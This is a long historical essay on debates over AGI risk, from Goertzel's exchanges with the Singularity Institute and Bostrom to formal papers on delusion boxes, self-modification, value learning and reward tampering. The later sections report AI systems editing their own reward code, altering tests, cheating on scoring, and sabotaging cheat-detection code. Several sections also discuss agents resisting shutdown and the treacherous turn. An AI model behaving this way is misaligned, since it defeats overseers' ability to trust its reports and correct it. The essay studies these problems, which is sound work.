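Goertzel replied in March that such a machine might be impossible to build. He argued that working everything out from an explicit goal takes a great deal of computing, so a real mind has to do much of its work through processes that don't refer to the goal. Over time, these processes would lead it to drop some goals and adopt others. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could revise its top goals as it learned from the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but said that the Institute, which paid people to think about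 such things full time, had none for the opposite view either.

His definition at least turns a feeling about the cosmos into a testable prediction. But a machine that drifts away from a strange goal involving Mickey Mouse won't necessarily become kind. It might adopt a more sophisticated goal that still has no place for people.

They also disagreed about probability. Muehlhauser wanted an AI to approximate ideal probabilistic reasoning as closely as its hardware allowed. Goertzel pointed out that the theorems behind this ideal rest on assumptions no real mind can meet. One is that every way of reaching a conclusion gives the same estimate. A person who estimates the cost of a holiday by adding up the items, and again by comparing it with last year's, will usually get two different totals, and only unlimited thinking time could guarantee a match. So the theorems don't show that a limited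 mind does best by approximating the ideal. OpenCog used probability as one method among several. Muehlhauser answered that science had outperformed faith and tradition because it came closer to the ideal, though it was still far from it.

One LessWrong reader thought the two sides had different machines in mind. The Institute's circle imagined a program with a formal theory of choice at its centre, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person. The reader added that the circle tended to assume, rather than argue, that a person-like AI wouldn't be person-like enough.

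Goertzel asked the Institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to the third when he said that the idea was commonly held at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He was as frustrated by this as Goertzel was, and promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. In a new paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel called this almost obvious, and said that he would stop his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive.

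In the same exchange, Goertzel rejected Omohundro's drives because he thought they would appear only among separate AIs competing for resources. Some of Omohundro's reasoning concerns competition, but his chess robot would have a reason to disable its off switch even without rivals.

### Wang's different picture

Muehlhauser published his dialogue with Pei Wang in April 2012. Wang didn't share Goertzel and Muehlhauser's starting point. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, so intelligence has little to do with how well a system achieves a given goal. On this view, AIXI isn't an ideal that real systems approximate, because its unlimited computing power removes the conditions that make intelligence necessary.

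Suppose somebody asks one of Wang's systems whether a bridge is safe and gives it a second to answer. If it has just been reading about floods, it may answer no. An hour later, with a minute to think and different information in memory, it may answer yes. The system is working properly both times, because it does what it can with the time and information available. But its behaviour depends on its whole history, so a proof about its original design would be little help in predicting what it will do after ten years of experience. Wang therefore put his hopes in education, and saw little chance of settling the question of friendliness before an AGI existed.

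Readers on LessWrong noticed that Wang didn't deny the danger. One took his position to be that AI threatened the world but the Institute could do nothing about it. Another replied that, whether or not the Institute could help, AGI researchers could, by not making AI more capable, but thought they had too much faith in technological progress to consider this seriously. A third defended the emphasis on education, arguing that even narrow learning programs needed long training and a human-level one would probably need something like a childhood.

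Wang's account explains why a proof might be unobtainable, but it doesn't make the machine any safer. If nobody can predict a system's behavior from its design, its builders have more reason to worry about giving it power. Education is also riskier for software than for children, because a parent's mistake affects one child, while a company can quickly make a million copies of a badly taught AI.

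### Bostrom's version of the argument

In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the kind of careful treatment that Muehlhauser had told Goertzel to expect. In a long review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) called the book the most rigorous presentation of the Scary Idea so far, but thought its arguments were no stronger than the Institute's. In 2010 he had listed Bostrom among the people who rejected the idea.

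He reduced the shared position of Bostrom and Yudkowsky to six claims and marked how far he accepted each one.

| Claim | Goertzel in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Known physics very likely permits superintelligence. | Tended to agree |
| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely way to reach it. | Tended to agree |
| People will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine will end up. | Tended to agree |
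| A human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, will probably stop pursuing those goals. | Tended to agree |
| A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely have goals that fit poorly with human values. | Partly agreed |
| This would quite likely end the human race. | Mostly disagreed |

Goertzel accepted much more of the Institute's argument than his reputation as an optimist suggests. As in 2002, he expected an AI's friendly goals to change, and he partly agreed that the new goals would fit badly with human ones. He did not accept the forecast of extinction, largely because a much more advanced mind might have no reason to harm people. It might find somewhere to live that we can't detect and leave us alone. He wrote that we can't estimate how likely this is, any more than ants can predict whether settlers on a new continent will destroy their nests. The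 comparison supports the Institute's forecast equally well, since settlers have destroyed many ants' nests without meaning any harm.

Goertzel was impatient with the thesis that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, because he wanted to know which combinations would really occur. He wrote that your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody plans for it. He similarly complained that Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek survival and resources could mean 90% of them or 0.01%.

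He also offered a new argument against the claim that advanced AIs would preserve their goals. He argued that a system willing to build any successor it can think of has more designs to choose from than one that will build only successors that share its goals, so it should win a contest for power. This may be correct, but it offers little comfort, because the winners would be systems that had kept whatever made their successors more powerful and dropped everything else, including any concern for people if it slowed them down.

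Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong, an idea much like Yudkowsky's selfish AI of 2003. Goertzel proposed that researchers study this by building agents well below human level and testing when they turn on their makers, and whether a close relationship with people makes this less likely. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

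The two sides also disagreed about who should do the work. Bostrom had discussed an international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation, under close surveillance. Goertzel called this thinking "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small and exceptionally rational elite could be trusted with the problem. He preferred open-source development, though he admitted that somebody could copy the code and use it for killer robots. He noted that neither model was winning, because companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were making most of the progress.

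### From *If Anyone Builds It* to the proposed slowdown

The Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, eventually published a plain statement of its case. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that these will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building it would therefore be lethally dangerous. They call human extinction "the expected outcome" if researchers use anything like present methods. Yudkowsky, one of the writers, also made the case that year in a book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

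This was the kind of argument Goertzel had asked for, but it didn't convince him. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he published on 1 October 2025, came to largely the same conclusion as his 2010 essay, by his own description. He wrote that nobody can rule out extinction, but that the argument from there to near certainty still has many gaps, and that nobody will build an AGI by picking a mind at random. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop their work, or at least to think hard about safety, and had shown them Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to build an AGI himself.

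Goertzel now cited language models, taking the fact that training can influence their behaviour as a hint that machines can learn values. He also claimed that the models show intelligence and values to be connected, as among animals, where mammals are both cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles. The first point is fair and counts against the argument from random minds. The second is weaker. Humans, the most intelligent mammals, have broad sympathies but also run slaughterhouses. And if developers can make a model kinder by training it differently, they can presumably make an equally capable one crueller, as one would expect if intelligence and values can vary separately.

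A reader pointed out that Goertzel had misdescribed the book by accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. Their claim concerns superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques. Goertzel himself thinks language models lack the design needed for human-level AGI, and he was building a different system, Hyperon, partly because he wanted one better suited to moral reflection. Both sides therefore distrusted the largest companies' methods, but they disagreed about whether anyone had a better one or would have one soon.

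In 2010 Goertzel had called provably safe AGI infeasible. He went further in May 2024 with a post in his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". Even so, he spent much of 2025 trying to prove something similar. In 2026 he described the result to Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said he had a reasonably rigorous argument that an already compassionate AGI with the right design and enough intelligence and computing power will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself, because it can simulate the effects of a change before making it.

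That is a real change from 2015, when he expected friendly goals to drift. But he couldn't extend the argument to a system that is only as intelligent as a human, because such a system can't model itself and its surroundings well enough. He also couldn't convince himself that an AGI that starts out nasty would become kind. These gaps matter because they affect the period that Goertzel told Shapira is the most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and other groups will be fighting to control systems that are not yet stable.

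He also expected that period to be short. In 2010 he wouldn't guess the odds of a hard takeoff, but now he thought AGI would probably arrive around 2029 and become far more capable within six to twelve months, partly by rewriting its own software to run ten or a hundred times more efficiently. He had moved most of the way to the Institute's position on this premise. His 2010 plan was for humanity to study early AGIs, develop a theory and then decide together what to do. All of that would now have to fit into those six to twelve months or be finished before they began.

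Goertzel's own experiments gave some support to the idea of learning by building. His team had made an agent called OmegaClaw that could rewrite its code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstood what people wanted, and it occasionally disabled itself, so the team had it test changes on a copy first. Goertzel had always expected early systems to teach this sort of lesson, and this one was easy to learn because the team could see when the agent had stopped working.

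When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel said that nobody could estimate it rationally and offered "π percent". Shapira then asked what he would do with a dial that halved the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, because he expected his own group to reach AGI first, and it would still be first if everyone went twice as fast. But the dial would also halve his group's lead. If his group were four years from AGI and its rivals six, turning the dial would leave it one year instead of two to make its system safe and influential before theirs arrived.

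In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Goertzel (2026) replied within days in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He took these warnings more seriously than earlier ones because they came from people who build AI, and he found much of what they said reasonable, including their claim that the work was going ahead without enough care. But he called the proposal dubious and saw in it the same mixture of sincere worry, self-interest and elitism that he had criticised before.

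Most of his explanation is about human motives. He argued that people evolved to look after both themselves and their group, and that they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two. What we call evil, in his account, usually appears when competition pushes a person, company or country out of balance. He included himself in this, and concluded that looking for the right people to control AGI was the wrong approach. But a slowdown could reduce the danger even if the companies proposing it would profit, so his analysis of motives doesn't settle whether a slowdown is a good idea. And if nobody can be trusted with AGI under competitive pressure, it is hard to see why Goertzel would want everyone to race twice as fast because he expects his own group to win.

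## The first formal safety papers at the AGI conferences of 2011 and 2012

When Goertzel asked the Singularity Institute in early 2012 for a rigorous argument that AGI would probably be destructive, some researchers at the AGI conferences were already using mathematics to study a smaller problem: whether an ideal agent would do what its designers intended. At AGI-11, in August 2011, Laurent Orseau, Mark Ring and Daniel Dewey argued that an agent built to seek reward would not.

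According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry on the subject, Yudkowsky had argued before the 2011 papers that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward. The 2011 papers added definitions precise enough that readers could check each step, or change one assumption and see what followed.

The organisers in Memphis had left the dangers of AGI to a workshop after the technical talks, but in 2011 the papers on the subject were part of the main proceedings. The editors, Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011), reported 103 submissions, of which the conference accepted 28 as full papers and 26 as short ones. Orseau and Ring's two papers opened the volume and won a prize for AGI theory named after Ray Solomonoff, whose work on prediction underlies AIXI. The volume also included a short paper by Yudkowsky on the complexity of human values, and a full paper in which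 Mark Waser proposed "universal benevolence" as a simpler and safer goal than Friendly AI. Hutter, Legg and Demis Hassabis were on the programme committee.

### The delusion box

Suppose a robot earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor. It can clean the floor, or it can hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own inputs a delusion box. The world sends out an observation *o*ₑ, the box applies a function *d* to it, and the agent receives the result:

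*o* = *d*(*o*ₑ)

At the start *d* changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at every step while also acting on the world. Ring and Orseau gave this box to four versions of an ideal agent modelled on AIXI. They differed only in what they valued and how they weighed the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observations and is never more than 1 per step. It can therefore set the box to report a reward of 1 for ever. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r* the average reward it would earn without using it. Per step, the two choices are worth

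use the box: at least *p*
don't use it: at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*)

The second line is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the agent would receive the full reward every time in a world without a box. The box is still the better choice once *p* is above 1 / (2 − *r*). An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. Higher rewards delay the tampering but don't prevent it, because exploring can make the agent almost certain that the box exists.

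The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but a series of three observations would count as success. It prefers to fake them if *p* is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It can set the box to show only zeros and then predict zeros.

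Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which values ruling out possible explanations of the world, gains little from the box. It learns nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself, so it keeps observing the real one. Ring and Orseau concluded that this might be the best kind of agent for an AGI.

Ring and Orseau's conclusion is about self-deception and doesn't show that the agent would be safe. An agent that values only knowledge would have no reason to spare a city if it could learn more by taking the city apart than by watching it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objected that the agent's goal was very specialised, whereas designers need a way to prevent self-deception in AIs built for many purposes. He also noted that the arguments, though formal in style, were not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau had labelled most of them "statements" and "arguments"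 instead of theorems and proofs.

### What a deluded agent would protect

Ring and Orseau pointed out that a reinforcement-learning agent that feeds itself perfect rewards can still see the world and reason about it, because it has to falsify only its reward. Such an agent might seem as harmless as a person in a drugged stupor, but that comparison fits the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents better, because they have to replace their view of the world with a false one.

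They then allowed the environment to read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the environment can replace that code only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report zero. The reinforcement-learning agent then receives a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact and 0 when it isn't. An agent whose only goal was to keep its code unchanged would receive the same scores, so the two behave identically if they know their environment fully.

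Omohundro's chess robot had to give up some games to protect itself, so small threats weren't worth guarding against. The deluded agent loses nothing by defending itself, because the box gives it the full reward whatever else it does. It can devote all its effort to defence, and even a tiny chance that somebody will switch it off is worth removing. Dewey made a related point in his own AGI-11 paper, writing that pleasure makes people less active, but an AI that had taken over its reward would keep acquiring energy, space and time to make sure that nobody could stop it.

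### The Simpleton Gambit

The companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), is about agents that can rewrite themselves. Orseau and Ring separate the agent's code, which is part of the world, from an imaginary machine that runs any code instantly. At each step the code produces an action and the next version of itself. The agent judges every possible successor by its present utility function, so it has no reason to choose one that would do worse by that standard. It may never need to rewrite itself, because it can work out what a better program would do and do the same.

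This changes if the environment can read the agent's code and respond to it. In what Orseau and Ring called the Simpleton Gambit, a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers an operation that will make you happy for ever but "as intelligent as a stone". A reinforcement-learning agent accepts under the same condition as before, when the probability that the offer is genuine is above 1 / (2 − *r*). People would hesitate because they care about things besides bliss, but this agent only adds up rewards.

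A goal-seeking agent accepts the operation if it seems to be the only way to reach its goal. A knowledge-seeking agent accepts if the world has become dull and will become complex only after the operation. It will then be too stupid to understand what it sees, but its utility function counts the explanations that its observations rule out, whether or not the agent understands them.

| Agent | What it values | Delusion box | Simpleton Gambit |
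|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Uses it | Accepts if the offer is probable enough |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, as soon as possible | Uses it | Accepts for some goals |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Uses it | Unclear |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out explanations | Doesn't use it consistently | Accepts |
| Survival | Keeping its code unchanged | Usually avoids it | Refuses |

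It is unclear whether the prediction-seeking agent would accept the offer, because it learns to predict well anyway after a limited number of mistakes and may have little to gain by the time it understands the offer.

Orseau and Ring also found that the usual standard for judging learning agents didn't work for agents that can rewrite themselves. Hutter compared a learning agent with an ideal one that has the same history and already knows the environment. An agent that can rewrite itself could pass this test by turning into a simpleton on the first step, because an ideal agent with the same history would be a simpleton too. Orseau and Ring looked for a better standard but couldn't find one without problems.

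### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), who gave the Singularity Institute as his affiliation, argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning was the wrong basis for an AGI. A reinforcement learning agent always has the goal of getting as much reward as possible, and training does not give it a different one. People therefore have to arrange the world so that the agent receives reward only when it does what they want. A more intelligent agent is better both at earning the reward as intended and at finding a way around the arrangement.

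His first alternative was an agent with a utility function *U* that scores its entire history of actions and observations. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would protect its goal, so it would not swap *U* for an easier function. It would also gain nothing by tampering with its sensors, provided that *U* accounts for their reliability. If the agent covered its camera, for example, that action would be part of its history, and *U* would give no weight to what the camera then reported. But someone would have to specify the right *U* before switching the agent on.

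Dewey therefore proposed giving the agent several candidate utility functions and a rule for deciding how probable each one is, given what has happened. He called this agent a value learner. It chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ P₁(*h* | action) × [ Σ P₂(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ]

where *h* is a possible complete history. The outer sum covers all the histories that might follow the action, and the inner one covers all the candidates for *U*.

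Suppose a gardening robot is uncertain whether its owner wants a neat lawn or a wildflower meadow. Based on the evidence so far, it assigns a 60% probability to the lawn.

| Action | Score if the owner wants a lawn | Score if the owner wants a meadow | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mow everything | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Mow only the paths | 6 | 8 | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 |

The owner probably wants a lawn, but the robot mows only the paths because mowing everything would be a bad mistake if the owner didn't want one. It would mow everything if the probability that the owner wants a lawn rose above two thirds.

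The formula also gives the robot a reason to ask. If it can find out for certain what the owner wants, it has a 60% chance of scoring 10 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, for an average of 9.2. Even if asking lowers the score by a point, 8.2 is better than 6.8. A robot trained on reward would treat the owner's approval as its goal, and might find a way to press the "well done" button itself. The value learner treats approval as evidence of what the owner wants, and a button press by the robot would provide no such evidence.

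*Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, explains why this agent wouldn't rewrite its own probabilities. The rule that links histories to utility functions is an abstract part of the calculation, so changing a number in the agent's memory doesn't change the rule's result for a given history. This assumes that the agent actually computes the formula, but a physical robot has to store its estimates somewhere and might act on a corrupted one.

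Dewey added that an agent whose probabilities obey the ordinary axioms can't deliberately make any candidate more probable. That holds if the owner's wish is a fact the robot can't influence. But if the designers tell the robot that the right garden is whichever one the owner names at noon, it has a reason to persuade the owner to name the lawn, because it will then score 10 instead of an average of 9.2. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied this problem, which arises because an agent already has values while it is learning new ones. He found a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but thought requiring this design might be too restrictive.

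The harder problem is how to choose the candidate utility functions and their probabilities, which Dewey called crucial and left open. If the owner mainly wants the robot not to disturb the hedgehogs, and neither candidate accounts for hedgehogs, no amount of evidence will make the robot careful around them. A list long enough to include everything people might want would also include many strange utility functions, and the rule would have to specify which observations count against them.

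The scores also need a common scale. If the designers multiply all the lawn scores by ten, the lawn candidate still ranks the two actions in the same order. But mowing everything is now worth 60 and mowing the paths 39.2, so the robot switches to mowing everything. The formula doesn't determine which scale is right.

The Institute continued to work on these questions. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm used examples from moral philosophy to argue that people find it difficult to say what they want. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considered how a system might learn values from labelled examples, and listed the open problems. The Institute had returned to Hibbard's old approach of training on examples, except that the agent would treat the result as uncertain.

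Dewey's paper also shows how far the Institute still was from mainstream machine learning. When Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of a draft to an online newsgroup in April 2011, another member, Curt Welch, asked how anyone could write a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning the field or its work. Welch agreed with Dewey that a reward maximiser would tamper with its reward. The published version does use the term "reinforcement learning", but apart from Hutter's work and a standard textbook, it cites only I. J. Good, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and a student dissertation.

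### Hibbard's second design

Hibbard answered all three papers within weeks, submitting *Model-based Utility Functions* to the AGI researchers' journal on 1 September 2011. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposed that an agent compute its utility in two steps, first using its observations to build a model of the world and then scoring the state of the world in that model.

He took the idea from his own motives. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about the dogs in his mental model rather than about seeing them. A film on television would give his eyes and ears false information, but it wouldn't change what he believed about his dogs because he knew it was a film.

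In formal terms, the agent finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, with shorter programs starting out as more probable. It then averages the utility of each possible state of affairs *z* in that program:

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

Hibbard worked this out for a tiny world of three switches, which turn on and off in a regular pattern with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent can see two of the switches and scores a point whenever it correctly names the position of the third. It can also use a delusion box to overwrite its view of the two. The agent can name the third switch's position reliably as long as it watches the other two. If it used the box, it would have to rely on the pattern, which has about a 50% chance of being disturbed within 69 steps. This would lower its expected score, so it doesn't use the box.

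This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, but it shows that their result depends on their three deluded agents computing utility from observations alone. Hibbard acknowledged that he had two worked examples and no general proof, and that in a world without disturbances, an agent that had learned the pattern could stop watching without loss. Because the agent has to learn its model, the designers must also describe what they care about before they know what the model will look like. To reward an agent for keeping John Smith healthy, for example, they have to describe John Smith and health well enough for the agent to find both in whatever model it builds.

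In 2001 Hibbard had wanted to reward a machine directly from a recogniser of happy faces and voices. The new design deals with false observations. A machine would gain nothing by holding a photograph of a smile up to its camera, because its model would contain a photograph and not a happy person. But the design still needs the right categories. If its description of a person also fits Yudkowsky's tiny smiling figures, the machine can accurately model a galaxy full of them and give it a high score.

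Hibbard was optimistic that machines could learn human values. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he called the Institute "overly pessimistic" on this point, since people are good at learning what others value. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he responded to the worry that the design needs an accurate model by arguing that an agent without one would have much simpler problems. For example, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good answer for large errors, but a machine can have a model accurate enough to keep it out of danger and still be wrong about whether the people it models are content.

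In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, one of his two papers for AGI-12, Hibbard (2012) turned the idea into a two-stage design. The first agent only learns a model of the world, which Hibbard argued it could do without seeking resources or protecting itself. The second agent uses the model to act on human values. Hibbard had just admitted that his 2001 machine would have altered people to make them easier to please. He now wanted the machine to judge future events by the values people already had, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. But people sometimes change their values for good reasons, and the designers would have to decide when the machine should take such changes into account.

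His other AGI-12 paper proposed software to simulate the future a given AI design would try to bring about, so that people could look for dangers before switching the AI on. The simulation could reveal a plan to fill the galaxy with smiling figures. It would be less useful if the danger was hard to see in the simulation, or if the simulated world left out its cause.

Hibbard's website describes *Model-based Utility Functions* as the paper that "solves the 'wireheading' problem", a stronger claim than he makes in the paper. Yampolskiy reviewed the proposals in 2013, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

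### Oxford, December 2012

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute hosted AGI-12 in Oxford from 8 to 11 December 2012. On the last two days the institute also held its own conference, AGI Impacts, which the philosopher Vincent Müller organised, on the effects and risks of AGI.

Bostrom gave one of the main talks at AGI-12, on how to control a superintelligence, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave another, on creativity. Orseau and Ring presented a measure of intelligence for an agent that is entirely part of its environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. In a second paper, they considered an agent whose memory the environment can alter, and found that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. The contributors to AGI Impacts included Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute, and Goertzel,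 who presented his goal-preserving design GOLEM.

The speakers clearly mixed. Bostrom addressed the people building AGI, and Goertzel, an editor of the AGI-12 proceedings, spoke at the meeting on risk. Müller and Bostrom later treated the participants of both meetings as one group in a survey of expert opinion. How far the audiences mixed is less clear, since people who came for cognitive architectures could have skipped the talks on catastrophe. But the two subjects were closer together than in Memphis, where the list of workshop speakers included nobody from the Singularity Institute's research side.

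The Institute also awarded a "Turing Prize for the Best AGI Safety Paper", which covered both conferences. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won it, according to Hibbard's 11 December entry in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the running list of news on his website. Hibbard became a research associate at the Institute the same month. He and the Institute had not resolved their 2003 argument about regulation, but they could work together on the mathematics.

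The paper had won a prize, but Hibbard (2019) wrote in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* that it had been largely forgotten. He was pleased to find very similar ideas in *Human Compatible*, a book published that year by Stuart Russell, a leading mainstream AI researcher, and took this as a form of vindication.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

The Institute built on Orseau and Ring's model of an agent inside its environment. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that changes itself only if it can prove the change acceptable. Methods of proof that are too strong become inconsistent and may lead the agent to approve obviously bad changes, while methods that are too weak prevent it from approving even obviously good ones. Hibbard returned to the problem of tampering in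 a January 2015 workshop paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, which proposed that an agent should learn a model of how it calculates value, to keep it from corrupting the source of its rewards.

At AGI-16, Hutter's group compared three ways an agent might judge a change to its own utility function. An agent that scores the future by whatever function it has at the time will switch to one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that overlooks how the change will affect its later actions may modify itself carelessly. An agent that foresees those actions and judges them by its present function can safely be allowed to modify itself. This supports Dewey's reasoning, but only for a perfectly rational agent. An agent that makes small mistakes may approve a slightly worse successor, which then makes larger ones, and its performance can deteriorate exponentially while its goals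 drift.

Orseau moved to DeepMind and, with Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, studied how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. In 2017 Orseau, Legg and several colleagues published a set of small test worlds for safety problems. In one of them, an agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered, and it can step onto a square that puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The bucket is a delusion box that a real program can find, and the standard learning programs the team tested learned to use it.

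Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument concerned agents like AIXI, which plan ahead for reward and so will tamper as soon as they work out that tampering would increase it. A trained language model does more of whatever was rewarded during training, and may never try a kind of tampering that it hasn't come across. The argument therefore doesn't establish that such a model will seize its reward.

Experiments have found that some models tamper with their own reward, though rarely. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never had a chance to do or been rewarded for doing. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in seven of those 45 it also changed the tests that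 might have revealed the edit. A version without the earlier training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

Cheating is much more common when a model can see how the scoring works. METR tested o3 in 2025 and found cheating in 0.7% of attempts at one set of software tasks and 30% at another, where the model could usually read the scoring code. This fits the role of *p* in Ring and Orseau's formula, since an agent has to know about the box before it can use it. But o3 received no reward during these tests, so it was acting on a habit of seeking high scores that it had learned in training, not on a calculation about future reward. Cheating has continued since then. Clark (2026) reported in the headline of *Import AI 472*, an AI research newsletter, that mathematics agents at DeepMind had also cheated.

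Such habits can spread to other behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks, for example by making a program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. When researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the programming tasks greatly reduced the spread, although the model kept cheating on those tasks.

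## Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg, who helped write the 2017 test worlds, had by then belonged to every side of the dispute. He had worked for Goertzel, debated AIXI with Yudkowsky on the AGI list and joined a leading machine learning group in London. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, although he thought AGI was the greatest danger of the century. Some of DeepMind's early funding came from people close to the Singularity Institute.

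### A doctorate on ideal agents

Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics and computer science, worked at Webmind and suggested the name "AGI" before moving to Lugano, Switzerland, to study under Hutter. Despres's early, undated *Interview with Shane Legg* records his interests at the time, which ranged from cognitive bias in financial markets to neural networks, with the safety of advanced AI listed last.

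He defended his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), on 17 June 2008. Most of it is mathematics about AIXI and the limits of programs that try to approximate it. In a result relevant to the argument about proof, Legg showed that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must be about as complex as those sequences, and that beyond a certain level of complexity nobody can prove that a particular program has this ability. If something similar is true of AGI, Goertzel was right to expect that people would find the best designs by experiment. But that would also have given the Institute more reason to worry, because people might build a very powerful learner without being able to prove how powerful it was.

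At the end of his thesis, Legg warned that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, since by definition it could achieve a vast range of goals almost anywhere. He thought even a small chance of building one in the foreseeable future was reason to prepare, because once it seemed likely, it would be too late to think the problems through. He did not propose a way to make such a machine safe. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his work.

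### Measuring intelligence with one number

Legg and Hutter had collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward, never more than 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. As in AIXI's formula, simple environments count most.

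Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. AIXI has the highest possible score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that repeats whatever has earned it reward would score higher.

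In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a different measure, based on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a mind achieves. The smaller the share, the higher the score. Legg objected in the comments that a high score should then indicate a powerful mind. Yet a program that sorts a shuffled pack of cards scores 226 bits for a trivial task, because it picks one arrangement out of about 2^226. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem by testing the same agent in many environments.

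Their own measure has a different weakness, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which they called the reference machine. They argued that the choice of machine hardly matters, since a program written for one needs only a fixed number of extra bits to run on another. But 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. The table compares a specialist and a generalist in three games, on two reference machines.

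| | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Game B | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Game C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the first machine the generalist scores about 0.09 and the specialist 0.02. On the second the specialist wins, by 0.5 to 0.26.

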